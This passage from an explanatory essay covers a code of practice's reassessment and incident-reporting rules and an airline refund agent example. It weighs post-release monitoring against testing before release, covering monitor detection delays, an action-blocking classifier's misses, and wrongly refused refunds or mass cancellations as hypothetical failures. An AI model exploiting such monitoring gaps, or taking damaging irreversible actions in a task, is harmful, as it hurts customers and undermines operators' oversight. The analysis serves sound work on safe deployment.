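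If the developer deliberately changes the model, it has to update the report and complete a full new risk assessment before releasing the change. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says developers must carry out the process before a significant update. In other cases, the code only requires developers to finish within a reasonable time. The developer also has to update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to a model already assessed.

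Between full assessments, developers run lighter automated tests at points they set in advance, such as a certain date, amount of training or number of users, and they monitor the model after release. They don't have to repeat any part of an assessment that is still valid. The code leaves developers largely free to decide which changes are "material", although much depends on that decision, and it doesn't specify a number of test runs. The rule on deliberate changes also wouldn't cover a fault like the ones in Anthropic's servers in 2025, because nobody intended it.

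The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. They start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A developer that takes two months to notice an incident can therefore still report it on time, so prompt reporting depends on monitoring that detects incidents quickly.

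An airline could write down in advance what would invalidate a test result. The refund agent's approval, for example, might lapse if the model's version changes, if weather claims exceed a fifth of all requests, or if six months pass.

### Could monitoring replace testing before release?

Skipping most tests and watching the agent closely after release has advantages. Real customers make requests that no tester would think of, the agent can't dismiss those requests as a simulation, and collecting them costs nothing extra. If the agent sends a clumsy message or wrongly refuses a refund, staff can apologise or pay the refund. For errors like these, an airline might learn more from a month of limited release than from another thousand simulated conversations.

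But monitoring can only detect a failure after it has happened, so even a perfect monitor that shuts the agent down at its first mistake allows one mistake. That is acceptable if the mistake costs $200, but not if the agent has cancelled every booking on a full flight and the airline has already resold the seats. In practice, detection is also slower. With the 20-a-day sample, it takes nine days to detect that failures have tripled, and the agent will have handled about 3,000 more requests in that time. An error that staff could have undone within an hour may be permanent by then.

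Blocking dangerous actions before they run, as Anthropic's classifier does, partly answers this objection, because the agent's first attempt need not do any damage. But the first attempt the classifier misses will do damage, so the airline would have to know what share of dangerous actions the classifier catches before relying on it. The only safe way to measure that is to plant dangerous actions in a copy of the system before release.

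The airline can therefore rely mainly on monitoring when it can undo what the agent does. For example, it can reverse a day-old cancellation if it holds the seats for a while. For actions such as cancelling all the bookings on a flight, it has to test the agent first or keep requiring a person's approval, as it would when widening the agent's permissions in stages.
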